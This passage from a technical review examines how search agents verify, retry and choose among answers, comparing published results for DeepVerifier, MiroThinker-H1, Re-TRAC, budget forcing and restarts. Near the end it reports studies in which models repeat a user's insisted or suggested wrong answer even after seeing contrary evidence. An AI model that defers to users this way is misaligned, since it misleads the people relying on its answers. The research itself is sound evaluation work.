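$$\tfrac{6}{7}W = 36, \qquad W = 42.$$

The other 48 answers were therefore right. The full version's recall was 71.43%, so it rejected 30 of the 42 wrong answers and missed 12. Its precision was 75%, so it rejected 40 answers in total, 10 of which were right. The same method gives the counts for the version without targeted questions.

| | Full version | No web access | No targeted questions |
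|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 42 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Wrong answers missed | 12 | 36 | 22 |
| Right answers rejected, of 48 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Correct verdicts, of 90 | 68 | 54 | 65 |
| Share of accepted answers that were right | 76% | 57% | 67% |

The judge without web access detected obvious problems, such as tool failures. It missed invented facts, overconfident claims and reliance on secondary sources, because these can look reasonable in the record of an attempt. Detecting them would have required checking the original source.

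The version without targeted questions could look at sources, but it tended to solve the whole task again and make the same reasoning errors as the original agent. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a team of agents for research and office work, warns of the same problem. Its verifiers work in a separate context so that the main agent's assumptions don't influence them. Each verifier gets one claim, the evidence for it and any requirement the claim must meet. It then looks for counterexamples, consults a different kind of source, or checks details such as names and dates. If the claim fails, the main agent reopens only that part of the work.

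Targeted questions help DeepVerifier catch more errors, but they also make it reject more right answers. The full version caught ten more wrong answers than the version without these questions and rejected seven more right ones, a net gain of three correct verdicts. The paper emphasizes F1, which combines precision and recall and rises from 61.5% to 73.2%. F1 makes the improvement look larger because it doesn't count right answers that were accepted. The test also doesn't show how much the list of failure types contributes, since the reduced version lacks the summary and the questions as well.

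Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how accurate the agent is. Nearly half of the answers in this test were wrong, so there were many errors to catch. If a better agent got 90 of 100 answers right and DeepVerifier's error rates stayed the same, DeepVerifier would catch about 7 of the 10 wrong answers but also reject about 19 of the 90 right ones, so most of its rejections would be mistakes. A newer model would probably make a better verifier than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it would need to reject far fewer right answers to be useful with a strong agent. A mistaken rejection does less harm if it only makes the agent try again, and Wan, Fang and colleagues use the verdicts to guide repeated attempts.

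### Checking steps during the search

A verifier that checks only the final answer runs too late to prevent the tool calls an agent makes while following a wrong lead. If the agent picks the wrong series at step 5, a check at step 6 could catch the mistake before the agent follows it to step 75.

*PANINI-DR* (2026) describes a system that checks the answer to each sub-question before using it. Ordinary software first checks that the answer has the right type and comes with evidence. A model then checks that the evidence supports the answer and rules out plausible alternatives. For example, if a sub-question asks who was US president when someone signed a document, the evidence has to show who held office on that date. The answer "Ronald Reagan" fails if the date falls outside his presidency, even if the page mentions him often. If a check fails, the system tells the researcher agent what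 is missing, and the agent can try again a limited number of times.

MiroThinker-H1 checks both individual steps and the whole trajectory. According to *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, an agent on a hard problem tends to take whichever action the model rates most probable, and its search can end up repeatedly confirming its existing assumptions. The step-level check, called the local verifier, prompts the agent to explore other possibilities and gather feedback from its tools. The global verifier organizes all the collected evidence and, if there isn't enough, sends the agent back to fill the gaps or try again. It then selects the answer with the most complete and reliable support.

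The reported gains are large.

| Test | MiroThinker-1.7 | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hard BrowseComp subset (295 questions), local verifier only | 32.1% | 58.5% |
| Average steps on that subset, including retries | 1,185 | 211 |
| All of BrowseComp, full MiroThinker-H1 | 74.0% | 88.2% |

The result on the subset is less impressive than it looks, because MiroMind chose questions that MiroThinker-1.7 frequently got wrong, which can make the baseline look worse than it is. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly and tries each one three times. If someone keeps only the questions it failed at least twice, its score on those attempts will average 25%, but it would average 50% on new attempts at the same questions. MiroMind doesn't say whether the 32.1% comes from the attempts used to select the questions or from new ones.

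Even with new attempts, the subset would be a poor test of the harm that checks can do. DeepVerifier's main weakness was rejecting right answers, and the baseline usually fails these questions, so there would be few right answers to reject. The gain on the subset is about 78 more correct answers. If the local verifier changed nothing on the rest of BrowseComp, it would add about 6 points to the overall score, less than half of the full system's 14.2-point gain.

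The local verifier is supposed to encourage more exploration, yet the average number of steps fell from 1,185 to 211. MiroMind describes this drop as a by-product it hadn't aimed for. The agent likely restarts less often. On BrowseComp, MiroThinker-1.7 can take up to 300 turns, and if it still has no answer, it discards everything and starts again, up to five times. An average of 1,185 steps equals about four full-length attempts, while 211 fits within one. The local verifier may therefore help mainly by getting the agent to an answer before it runs out of turns.

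The full BrowseComp result doesn't have the selection problem, but it used much more compute. MiroThinker-H1 scored 85.9% with 16 times the compute, its default setting, and 88.2% with 64 times. An agent can also improve by making more attempts and choosing among them, without checking individual steps. The paper doesn't test MiroThinker-1.7 with the same compute and no verifiers, so it can't separate the effect of the verifiers from that of the extra compute.

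The paper also describes both verifiers in only two paragraphs, which don't include the verifiers' instructions, explain when the local one intervenes, or specify what counts as enough evidence for the global one. MiroMind released MiroThinker-1.7 and a smaller version as open models, but not H1, so other researchers can't easily fill in these gaps. The results show that the complete system is very good at BrowseComp, but they are much weaker evidence that the checks are the reason.

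### Training a model to check its own progress

*Sage-A1.5* (2026) provides a fairer comparison. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained a model to decide when to stop and review its evidence. To make the training examples, they had one model search while a second supervised. The supervisor stepped in when the searcher repeated itself, made no progress or reached an important conclusion. It separated confirmed facts from guesses and suggested what to try next. The researchers then removed the supervisor's messages and wrote its reflections into the searcher's thoughts, so that the trained model would learn to reflect without a supervisor.

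A line in the model's instructions turns this behaviour on. The researchers could therefore test the same model with and without it.

| | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp accuracy | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Turns per question | 84.8 | 82.1 |
| Tokens written per question | 23,245 | 21,962 |

The gain of 4.5 points is much smaller than MiroThinker-H1's, but it is easier to interpret because both scores come from the same model and the extra accuracy doesn't come from a longer search. The figures for turns and tokens include only questions that the model answered in both modes, so they may not reflect the hardest ones. The table also doesn't show the full effect of the training. Even with the checks off, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 61.0% for the model it started from, and some of that improvement may come from training on examples of good checking.

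The checks can change a model's answer. In one BrowseComp question, the task was to find the first name of an actor's first wife, and the clues included his role as a police commissioner in a film. At turn 20, the trained model identified that its evidence supported only some of the clues and that its recent searches had added little. It switched to looking up film credits and marriages, and reached the right answer at turn 30. A baseline model kept searching broadly and identified the actor as Tom Selleck, because it treated a television role as the film role. It gave the wrong name after 48 turns.

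## Retrying and choosing among several attempts

When a check rejects an answer, the agent can continue from where it stopped, start again from the question with an empty context, or keep part of the failed attempt. The main choice is how much to keep, and keeping more doesn't always help.

| Method | What the next try keeps | Failure it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failed tool call | The whole context | A busy server or a dropped connection |
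| Budget forcing: telling an agent that has answered to keep searching | The whole context, including the answer | Stopping too early |
| Retrying with feedback | At least the verifier's comments | A specific mistake that a verifier can point out |
| Restarting | Only the question and the standing instructions | A context full of dead ends, or no answer at all |
| Running attempts in parallel | Nothing, but the harness keeps every final answer and chooses among them | An unlucky start |

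A system called Re-TRAC falls between feedback and a restart. It throws away the trajectory but gives the next attempt a summary of it.

### Repeating a failed tool call

The harness can usually retry a failed request without involving the model. The harness that Zhu and colleagues use with Marco waits longer after each temporary failure, for example one second, then two, then four, to give an overloaded server time to recover. It also stores the results of earlier queries and page visits, so a repeated request often doesn't need the web.

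If one call in ten fails and the failures are independent, three tries in a row will all fail only one time in a thousand. But a request for a deleted page fails every time, and so does a request with a misnamed parameter. After a few tries, the harness should stop retrying and let the model try another page or correct the request. If a search runs properly but returns nothing useful, the model needs to write a new query, because repeating the old one only wastes time.

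### Budget forcing

Zeng and colleagues found that agents often stop early even when they have plenty of tool calls left. Raising the limit does little to change this. For example, Qwen3-2507 made only slightly more calls when its limit rose from 15 to 50, and its accuracy sometimes fell.

In budget forcing, when the model gives a final answer, the harness grants it more tool calls and prompts it to explore other solution paths or search strategies. After one round, GLM-4.5 made more than twice as many tool calls, and its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 19% to 27%. Qwen3-2507's accuracy rose from 8% to 18% over several rounds.

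The gains don't last. Zeng and colleagues kept adding rounds until accuracy stopped improving.

| Model | Calls added per round | Rounds tried | Rounds at the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| K2 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 15 | 7 | 5 |

They think models struggle to reason coherently over very long trajectories. Another likely cause is that the old answer stays in the context. If the agent in the video-game run has just answered "Series A II" and the harness prompts it to continue, it may well use the extra calls to look for more support for Series A.

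On easier tests the method sometimes didn't help. GLM-4.5 did best without it on GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, and K2 did best without it on BrowseComp-ZH and xBench-DeepSearch. If an agent's answer is already right, the method can only change the result by replacing that answer with a wrong one.

The BrowseComp results come from a random sample of 100 questions, so GLM-4.5's gain from 19% to 27% is eight questions. A score of 27% on a sample that size has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that margin suggests, because both scores use the same questions. But in another part of the study, GLM-4.5 scored 16%, not 19%, with a single attempt and the same limit of 50 calls. Budget forcing probably helps on hard questions, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

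### Retrying with a verifier's feedback

Unlike budget forcing, DeepVerifier tells the agent what was wrong with its answer. When it rejects an answer, its judge writes instructions for the next attempt, including mistakes to avoid. If the right answer has already appeared in the trajectory or during the checks, the judge suggests it. In the video-game run, the feedback might be that the fourth game already had a Chinese dub, so the agent should look for another series. The loop ends when the verifier accepts an answer or the agent reaches the retry limit.

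Wan, Fang and colleagues ran up to ten rounds of feedback with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both agent and verifier.

| Test | No feedback | Best round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, all tasks | about 52% | 60.1% (round 4) | about 59% |
| GAIA, web tasks only | about 52% | 63.5% | about 62% |
| xBench-DeepSearch | 41% | 47% (round 2) | 44% |
| BrowseComp | 5% | 10% (rounds 2 and 3) | 9% |

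The best-round figures overstate the benefit, because identifying the best round requires marking the answers from every round. On xBench-DeepSearch the score fell from 47% in round 2 to 41% in round 3, then rose to 45% in round 4, so a final gain of three points is weak evidence of a benefit. On BrowseComp the score nearly doubled, but the agent still got nine questions in ten wrong.

The GAIA result is more convincing, partly because accuracy improved most on the tasks where DeepVerifier should help most. After ten rounds, accuracy was 11 points higher on the web tasks but only about one point higher on the tasks that involve files, reasoning and other skills. DeepVerifier works by looking things up, so it can help less when the mistake isn't about a source.

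Weaker models gain less. With GPT-4.1, accuracy on GAIA rose from 29.5% to 32.5% at best. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by 5.5 points after training on 4,646 examples of verification steps mixed with ordinary agent examples, while a model trained only on the ordinary examples improved by 2.6 points. Small models apparently need some training on verification before they can use feedback.

#### Why accuracy peaks and then slips

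A retry can fix a wrong answer, and it can also spoil a right one that the verifier rejected by mistake. In the test of the verifier on 90 web tasks, DeepVerifier rejected 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Let $f$ be the share of those wrong answers that a retry fixes, and $g$ the share of those right answers that it spoils. The change in the number of right answers is then

$$30f - 10g.$$

If the agent fixes half of the 30 wrong answers and spoils three of the ten right ones, it ends up with 12 more right answers. But $f$, the share of wrong answers it fixes, falls from round to round, because the agent fixes the easy mistakes first and is left with the questions it keeps getting wrong. There is no similar reason for $g$, the share of right answers it spoils, to fall. Wan, Fang and colleagues found that changes from wrong to right were more common at first but quickly became rarer, while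 changes from right to wrong were less common but continued. They say this is why accuracy peaks around the fourth round.

The same calculation shows why feedback is riskier for a strong agent. When 90% of the answers are right, most of DeepVerifier's rejections are mistakes. To break even, the agent has to correct wrong answers at more than two and a half times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

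#### The same errors come back

DeepVerifier's own error rates suggest that retrying should have worked much better than it did. In the test on 90 answers, it accepted 50, of which 38 were right. Suppose that every retry is independent of the last attempt, with the same chance of being right, and that the verifier keeps making mistakes at the same rates. Every batch of accepted answers then has the same mix, 38 right in every 50, or 76%. The verifier rejects four-ninths of the answers each time, and the starting accuracy of 53.3% is 22.7 points below 76%, so accuracy after $n$ retries would be

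$$76\% - 22.7\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{9}\right)^n.$$

This gives 66% after one retry and 75% after four. The highest accuracy Wan, Fang and colleagues observed on the web tasks was 63.5%, about 57 right answers out of 90.

The shortfall is larger than it looks, because 38 of those 57 answers were right and accepted from the start. The agent therefore got about 19 right answers by retrying the 40 questions whose answers were rejected, while independent retries would have produced about 30. Ten of the 40 rejected answers had been right. If the agent got all ten right again, it corrected only about nine of the 30 wrong answers. These counts are approximate because the agent's initial accuracy was slightly lower in the retry experiment than in the test of the verifier.

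The most likely explanation is that the retries weren't independent. Wan, Fang and colleagues point out that errors in one run tend to recur in others. A question that the agent got wrong is harder than average, and the page that misled it is still near the top of the search results. The verifier also uses the same model, so it may accept the same wrong answer each time. And feedback often rules out one option without indicating what to try next, so an agent that learns that Series A is wrong still has every other series to search.

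Outside feedback seems to be better than none. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* examines agents that revise reports, which graders mark against a list of criteria. When agents revised without outside feedback, their reports stopped meeting about as many criteria as they newly met. One round of guidance about gaps in the agents' research substantially improved the reports.

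But feedback can also push a model into answering when it should stay undecided. In *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026), a model judged whether 32 Java programs met a stated requirement. Without feedback, it averaged 12.7 right verdicts, 1 wrong and 18.3 undecided. When it saw the raw output of an automatic checking tool, it gave 22 right verdicts, 7 wrong and 3 undecided. A fixed rule that combined the tool's result with a test run of the program got 26 right, none wrong and 6 undecided. The model never saw the result of the test run, so it may have made its mistakes because it lacked that information. A search agent could similarly respond to a verifier's rejection by offering a new answer, whether or not it has found better evidence.

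### Restarting from the question alone

A restart removes the agent's earlier mistakes from the context so that the agent can't build on them. Marco restarts after certain signs of trouble, such as reaching the step limit or failing to solve the question. The harness then deletes every tool call, result and thought, and keeps only the question and the standing instructions. Marco can make up to 600 tool calls per question.

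Zhu and colleagues tested restarts alone and then restarts with checks, without any further training.

| | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp, 200 questions | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 61.2% | 75.0% | 17.3% | 29.3% |
| Restarts | 61.5% | 72.0% | 23.7% | 38.9% |
| Change from restarts | +0.3 | −3.0 | +6.4 | +9.6 |
| Restarts and checks | 69.9% | 82.0% | 32.3% | 47.1% |
| Further change from checks | +8.4 | +10.0 | +8.6 | +8.2 |

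Restarts helped on the two tests where the agent usually fails, but not on GAIA or xBench-DeepSearch, where it usually succeeds. This may be because the agent runs out of steps more often on the harder tests. A BrowseComp question can easily use up the step limit, and an agent that has run out of steps loses little by starting again. On GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, the agent more often finishes with an answer, and a harness without a verifier can't detect when that answer is wrong, so it won't restart. The change on GAIA is less than one question, and the drop on xBench-DeepSearch could be chance.

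Checks added 8 to 10 points on each of the four tests, a much more even gain. They let the harness respond when the agent has finished but its answer is wrong. Each time Marco proposes an answer, the harness applies simple rules, and then Marco checks the answer itself, acting as a verifier. If Marco has calls left, it can look for other candidates. At the end, it compares all the candidates and picks one.

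The last step up in the table therefore combines checking each answer, searching for more candidates, and choosing among them. Some of the gain may come just from more searching within the 600-call budget. Zhu and colleagues also didn't run checks without restarts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the checks would work alone. Still, it shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can check its own answers well enough to be useful, which was in some doubt after the results with small models and DeepVerifier.

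The strongest evidence for forgetting failed attempts comes from mathematics. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), the model DeepSeek-Prover had up to 64 attempts at each of 11 problems, and a program checked every proof. The model solved the problem in 24.5% of runs when it could see its earlier failed proofs, compared with 75.3% when it had 64 fresh attempts. Adding correct explanations of the errors to the failed proofs left the rate at 24.5%.

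Eleven problems is a small set, but the gap is so wide that it is probably not due to chance. The lesson may not fully apply to search, though. A failed proof is mostly the model's own text and may contain nothing worth keeping, whereas a failed search usually contains real evidence, such as a list of release dates or proof that a candidate is wrong, which the agent has to find again if it restarts.

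### Running attempts in parallel

An agent can also make several attempts at once and choose among the answers. The usual measure of what this could achieve is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right.

Zeng and colleagues ran GLM-4.5 32 times on each of their 100 BrowseComp questions. One attempt was right 16% of the time, and pass@32 was 67%. The model can therefore find far more answers than a single attempt suggests. But if every attempt at every question had an independent 16% chance of success, pass@32 would be

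$$1 - 0.84^{32} = 99.6\%.$$

The model failed all 32 attempts at about a third of the questions. More attempts help when a failure is due to bad luck, but on these questions the model probably lacks a search strategy that works or makes the same mistake each time.

Pass@k also depends on knowing which answer is right, whereas a real system has to choose without the answer key. The simplest way is majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer. That answer doesn't need an actual majority, so voting can work even when only 16% of attempts succeed. Wrong answers to a BrowseComp question tend to be scattered, so a right answer that appears five times in 32 can still be the most common. With 32 attempts, voting reached 40.8%, well above 16% but well below 67%. For K2, at least one of 16 attempts was right on about 34% of questions, but voting got only about 12%.

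A verifier can do better by giving each answer a confidence score. If attempt $i$ gives answer $y_i$ and the verifier's confidence in it is $c_i$, weighted voting picks the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{i\,:\,y_i = y} c_i.$$

Best-of-k instead takes the single answer with the highest score. The three rules can disagree, as in this invented example of eight attempts at the video-game question.

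| Answer | Attempts | Confidence in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A II | 3 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Series B III | 2 | 0.90, 0.80 | 1.70 |
| Series C II | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Two other games | 1 each | 0.10 each | 0.10 each |

Majority voting picks Series A II, weighted voting picks Series B III, and best-of-8 picks Series C II. Best-of-8 depends entirely on one score, so one check that scores an answer too high can decide the result. Weighted voting is safer if some scores are wrong, unless the agent keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

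For GLM-4.5, the verifier was a much better use of tool calls than more attempts.

| Starting from majority voting over 8 attempts (35.7%) | Accuracy | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Run 24 more attempts and vote again | 40.8% | about 560 |
| Check the 8 answers and use weighted voting | 45% | about 100 |

On the 100 questions, the extra attempts used about 11,000 tool calls for each additional right answer, while the checks used about 1,100. The two methods may be equally accurate, since the lead of 45% over 40.8% is only about four questions, but the difference in tool calls is too large to dismiss in the same way.

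Checks have this advantage mainly because they help the harness recognise a right answer that it already has, and GLM-4.5 had more trouble recognising right answers than finding them. A smaller reason is that checks are shorter. The eight checks averaged about 12 calls each, and the 24 extra attempts about 23. (GLM-4.5's average of 75 calls per BrowseComp question doesn't apply here, because these attempts had a limit of 50 and no budget forcing.)

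Checking the same answer several times and averaging the scores helps too. Using best-of-8 on 100 BrowseComp-ZH questions, K2 scored 31% with one check per answer and 36% with several. GLM-4.5 reached 54% on BrowseComp with all the methods combined, including a round of budget forcing, 32 attempts and repeated checks. A similar combination added only 8 points on GAIA, where a check often repeats most of the original work.

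Different models can do the searching and the checking. Tongyi DeepResearch searches well but did poorly as a verifier, so Zeng and colleagues used GLM-4.5 to check its answers. With 16 attempts, Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 43% to 69%. Using a different model as the verifier may also help with recurring errors, because two models are less likely to make the same mistake, though the study doesn't test this directly.

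### Carrying a summary forward

When attempts run in parallel, one can't use what the others find. If one of eight attempts rules out a candidate answer, the other seven may still make 20 tool calls each investigating it. Re-TRAC instead runs the attempts one after another and passes the findings from each to the next.

In *RE-TRAC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that agents in failed runs often list several possibilities, follow one, and never return to the others. They used a language model to read the trajectories and found this pattern in 93.0% of GLM-4.7's failed BrowseComp runs, 92.7% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 83.4% of Tongyi DeepResearch's. These figures don't prove that the omission caused the failures, because the analysis covers only failed runs. Successful runs probably leave possibilities unexplored too, since an agent that finds the answer has no reason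 to go back.

After attempt $t$, the model compresses its trajectory $\tau_t$ and the previous summary $S_{t-1}$ into a new summary:

$$S_t = \mathrm{Compress}(\tau_t, S_{t-1}).$$

The next attempt begins with this summary and none of the old tool results. It has three main parts.

| Part of the summary | What it might contain in the video-game run |
|---|---|
| Conclusions so far | No answer yet; Series A fits three clues but fails on the dub |
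| Evidence and its sources | The language list for the fourth game shows a Chinese dub |
| Open questions and paths | Photographer clue unresolved; two other series named in the search results but never opened |

The process runs for eight rounds by default. The harness takes the last round's answer as final, without voting or choosing among the eight.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared this with eight independent attempts on 300 BrowseComp questions. Weighted voting and best-of-8 used each model's own confidence ratings, without a separate verifier.

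| Model | One attempt | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Best-of-8 | Re-TRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 25.7% | 34.0% | 46.7% | 43.3% | 46.8% |
| o3 | 54.9% | 64.3% | 69.0% | 68.0% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 48.3% | 61.7% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.3% | 55.7% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 60.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37.7% | 41.7% | 48.0% | 42.3% | 60.7% |

Re-TRAC had the highest score every time, but for the three OpenAI models it led weighted voting by at most two points, which is too little to mean much. In a separate experiment, o3 scored 71.7% with Re-TRAC, about two points more than in this table, so repeating the experiment can change the score by more than the lead. GLM-4.7's gain of nearly 13 points over weighted voting is clearly real. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that GLM-4.7 is worse at judging its own answers. Voting by confidence depends on that judgement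 more than Re-TRAC does.

The stronger argument for Re-TRAC is that, with o3, it used about half as many tokens and tool calls as eight independent attempts. It used fewer because later rounds don't repeat searches that earlier rounds have settled. It doesn't save time, though, because each round has to wait for the one before it, while independent attempts can all run at once.

A summary can also mislead. In early tests, models relied on it too much and kept following the same path. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to judge whether the summary was valuable and to widen the search as much as possible. After eight rounds, o3's accuracy was 71.7% with the instruction and 68.9% without it. DeepSeek-Prover had a similar but more severe problem when it could see its failed proofs. If the summary wrongly records that the fourth game had no Chinese dub, every later attempt starts from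 that mistake, and the agent may be less likely to open the page again.

The quality of the summary matters most for small models. A 4-billion-parameter model trained to use Re-TRAC scored 30.0% when it wrote its own summaries and 38.5% when GLM-4.7 wrote them. A 30-billion-parameter model scored about the same either way (53.0% and 52.4%). Small models also need the training, because a good retry method can't make up for poor search skills. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 2.7% with the same eight rounds.

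### When to stop

Every retry method needs a rule for ending, and each rule has its own way of going wrong.

The simplest stopping rule is a limit on tool calls, such as Marco's limit of 600. This limits the resources a run can use, but it applies regardless of progress, so it can cut off an agent that is about to succeed. Budget forcing shows the opposite problem, in which an agent makes calls just because they are available.

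A sensible limit on rounds is easier to choose, because most of the benefit comes early. In the experiment where o3 reached 71.7%, its accuracy changed as follows.

| Re-TRAC round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.1% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 67.0% | 69.3% | 70.0% | 71.0% | 71.7% |

Stopping after four of the eight rounds would keep about 70% of the total gain and save somewhat less than half of the cost, since later rounds are cheaper. The eighth round added 0.7 points, or about two questions out of 300. A developer who pays per call would probably stop at four or five rounds, while one competing for the top of a leaderboard would run all eight. With DeepVerifier, running more rounds after accuracy peaks costs money and lowers accuracy, and Wan, Fang and colleagues suggest stopping after three or four.

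Re-TRAC runs a fixed number of rounds, which wastes effort on questions that the agent answered correctly the first time. With o3, these were more than half of the questions. Stopping when a verifier accepts the answer avoids this. DeepVerifier accepted 50 of 90 answers in its test. If it accepted the same share on every attempt, the agent would need an average of $90/50 = 1.8$ attempts per question. The real average must be higher, because the agent keeps failing on the hard questions.

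An agent that stops at the first accepted answer cannot correct a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. DeepVerifier accepted 12 of the 42 wrong answers in that test, so accuracy could not exceed $78/90$, or 87%, even if retries fixed everything else. Marco's rule is more cautious because the agent can keep looking for other answers after one has passed its check, then compare them all at the end. This uses more calls on questions it had already answered correctly, but gives it a second chance to notice a mistake.

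An agent can stop retrying once several attempts agree, which requires no verifier. But attempts can also agree because they all made the same error. The rule therefore suits questions where wrong answers tend to differ, as they often do on BrowseComp, and is risky where one wrong answer is much more likely than the others.

The harness also needs a rule for what to return when the budget runs out and no answer has passed verification. Marco picks among its candidates, and Re-TRAC returns the output of its last round. Both are reasonable on a benchmark where a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank. A person who plans to act on the result may be better off with "not found" and a list of the clues the agent couldn't confirm.

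## Errors that the agent's own checks miss

An agent's check can miss an error for the same reasons that the agent repeats the error when it retries. In the video-game run, the same model may misread the fourth game's language list both when it answers and when it checks. If the list itself is wrong, even a different model will probably make the same mistake. A verifier also starts from the proposed answer, so it will probably search for Series A by name and mostly find pages about it.

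### Showing a model its own wrong answer

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, measured how strongly a first guess influences the next answer. They asked four open models the BrowseComp-Plus questions without any documents and kept the cases where a model gave a definite wrong answer. They then asked those questions again in a conversation that already contained the wrong answer. The study covers 709 questions, but each model got a different subset because each had made different mistakes.

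Either the model's earlier message offered the wrong answer as an unsure guess, the earlier message stated it as the answer, or the user claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. The model also received a set of passages, which included the right answer in one version of the test. The models couldn't search in this part of the study, so their errors couldn't come from a failure to find the evidence.

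The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the right answer was in the passages.

| Model | Questions | Confident earlier answer | User insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 523 | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss | 493 | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma | 542 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 285 | 0.0 | −3.5 |

Nemotron got 73.2% of its questions right when it saw no earlier answer, and 40.3% when the user insisted on a wrong answer. When it saw a confident earlier answer, 102 of its answers changed from right to wrong and 18 changed from wrong to right. Some changes would happen by chance, because each model answered only once per condition, but this split is far too lopsided to be chance.

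gpt-oss reacted differently to an insistent user. Among the 468 questions it had answered correctly, it declined to answer 34 and repeated the wrong answer on 19. Declining does less harm, since the user at least knows that the question is still open. The test can't show how much of this is due to pressure, because the insistent user also asks for confirmation, and a model that replies "I can't confirm that" counts as declining.

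An earlier answer influences a model much more when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is in the middle of a search. When the passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer, 81.8% of the models' definite answers repeated a confident earlier one, compared with 9.2% when the passages contained the right answer. Given only the passages without the answer, Gemma declined to answer 383 questions. When the conversation also included its confident earlier answer, it gave that wrong answer on 160 of them.

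### Failures to find, open, revise and deliver

Pagadala and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents with up to 20 rounds of tool calls. These runs and the first part of the study show four distinct ways an error can survive.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| To find | The page with the answer never appears in the search results | The page appeared in only 31–44% of unaided runs |
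| To open | The page appears, but the agent doesn't read it | With the page at the top of the first results, agents opened a source that settles the question in only 36–46% of runs |
| To revise | The model has the right passage but repeats its earlier answer | 27.5% of the time for Nemotron after a confident earlier answer, and 3% or less for the other three models |
| To deliver | The agent has the right passage but gives no answer | 19 of 51 runs for Nemotron |

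Putting the decisive passage in the context, rather than an unhelpful one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. The effect is large, though the tests used only about 25 questions. Most of Qwen3.5's errors therefore came from failing to find or open the right page.

Nemotron often failed later. In 19 runs, it kept searching until it reached the limit and then gave no answer, even when the harness prompted it for one. Given the same passages without a search tool, it answered 89% correctly. The researchers had turned off the model's thinking for the search runs, so the failure may be less common in normal use. Still, counting these runs as ordinary wrong answers would make it look as if Nemotron had misread the evidence.

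Returning more search results did not clearly improve the agents' accuracy. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of answer-containing pages that the agents found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points either way. A developer who measured only the share of pages found would think the change had worked.

In a separate set of runs on 100 questions, the conversation already contained a tentative wrong guess when the agent started. The share of runs that ended in that guess rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Accuracy didn't clearly fall. It went from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 19% for Nemotron. On questions this hard, the guess mostly changed which wrong answer the agent gave.

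### Result order, dead ends and suggested answers

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) studied what changes during the search itself. They built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents about invented people and events. A model can't answer from memory in such a world, and the researchers know which answer each document supports. They tested ten models for three biases known from human psychology.

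Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information received. In a test of ten models, the agent's first search always returned the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, agents gave that answer 8 to 66 points more often, depending on the model, and the effect was clear for nine of the ten. When the models received all the evidence at once and didn't have to search, its order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten.

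This result may reflect how agents break ties more than how they ignore good evidence. In one world, one document says that Maren Morrow directed a symposium, and another says that Ines Ashdown did. The agent had three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents, so it had little basis for choosing. Several models usually declined to choose, which seems sensible. But the models that did choose shouldn't have relied on the order of the documents. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of the runs where the wrong document came first and it had also opened the right one.

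The sunk cost fallacy is continuing with something because of the effort already spent on it. Xiao and Yu gave agents either a record of ten search steps that led to a dead end or a record of ten equally long steps of neutral work, and measured how often the agents switched to a more productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in every run without a record, in 87% of runs after neutral work and in 23.5% after the dead end. For seven other models, the dead end reduced switching by 4 to 17 percentage points compared with neutral work.

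Whether the record described the work as the agent's own or another assistant's made no detectable difference. In people, psychologists link sunk cost to feeling responsible for the original decision, so the term may not fit here. The agents seem to follow whatever direction the context suggests. If so, passing the full record to a second agent probably won't help, while a restart removes the dead end along with the rest of the record.

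Confirmation bias means favouring evidence for what one already believes. In this test, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. Six models became much less accurate, but they went wrong at different stages. The first three columns of figures show drops in percentage points compared with runs where the user suggested no answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Runs that found opposing evidence | Runs that opened it | Repeated the suggestion after opening it |
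|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
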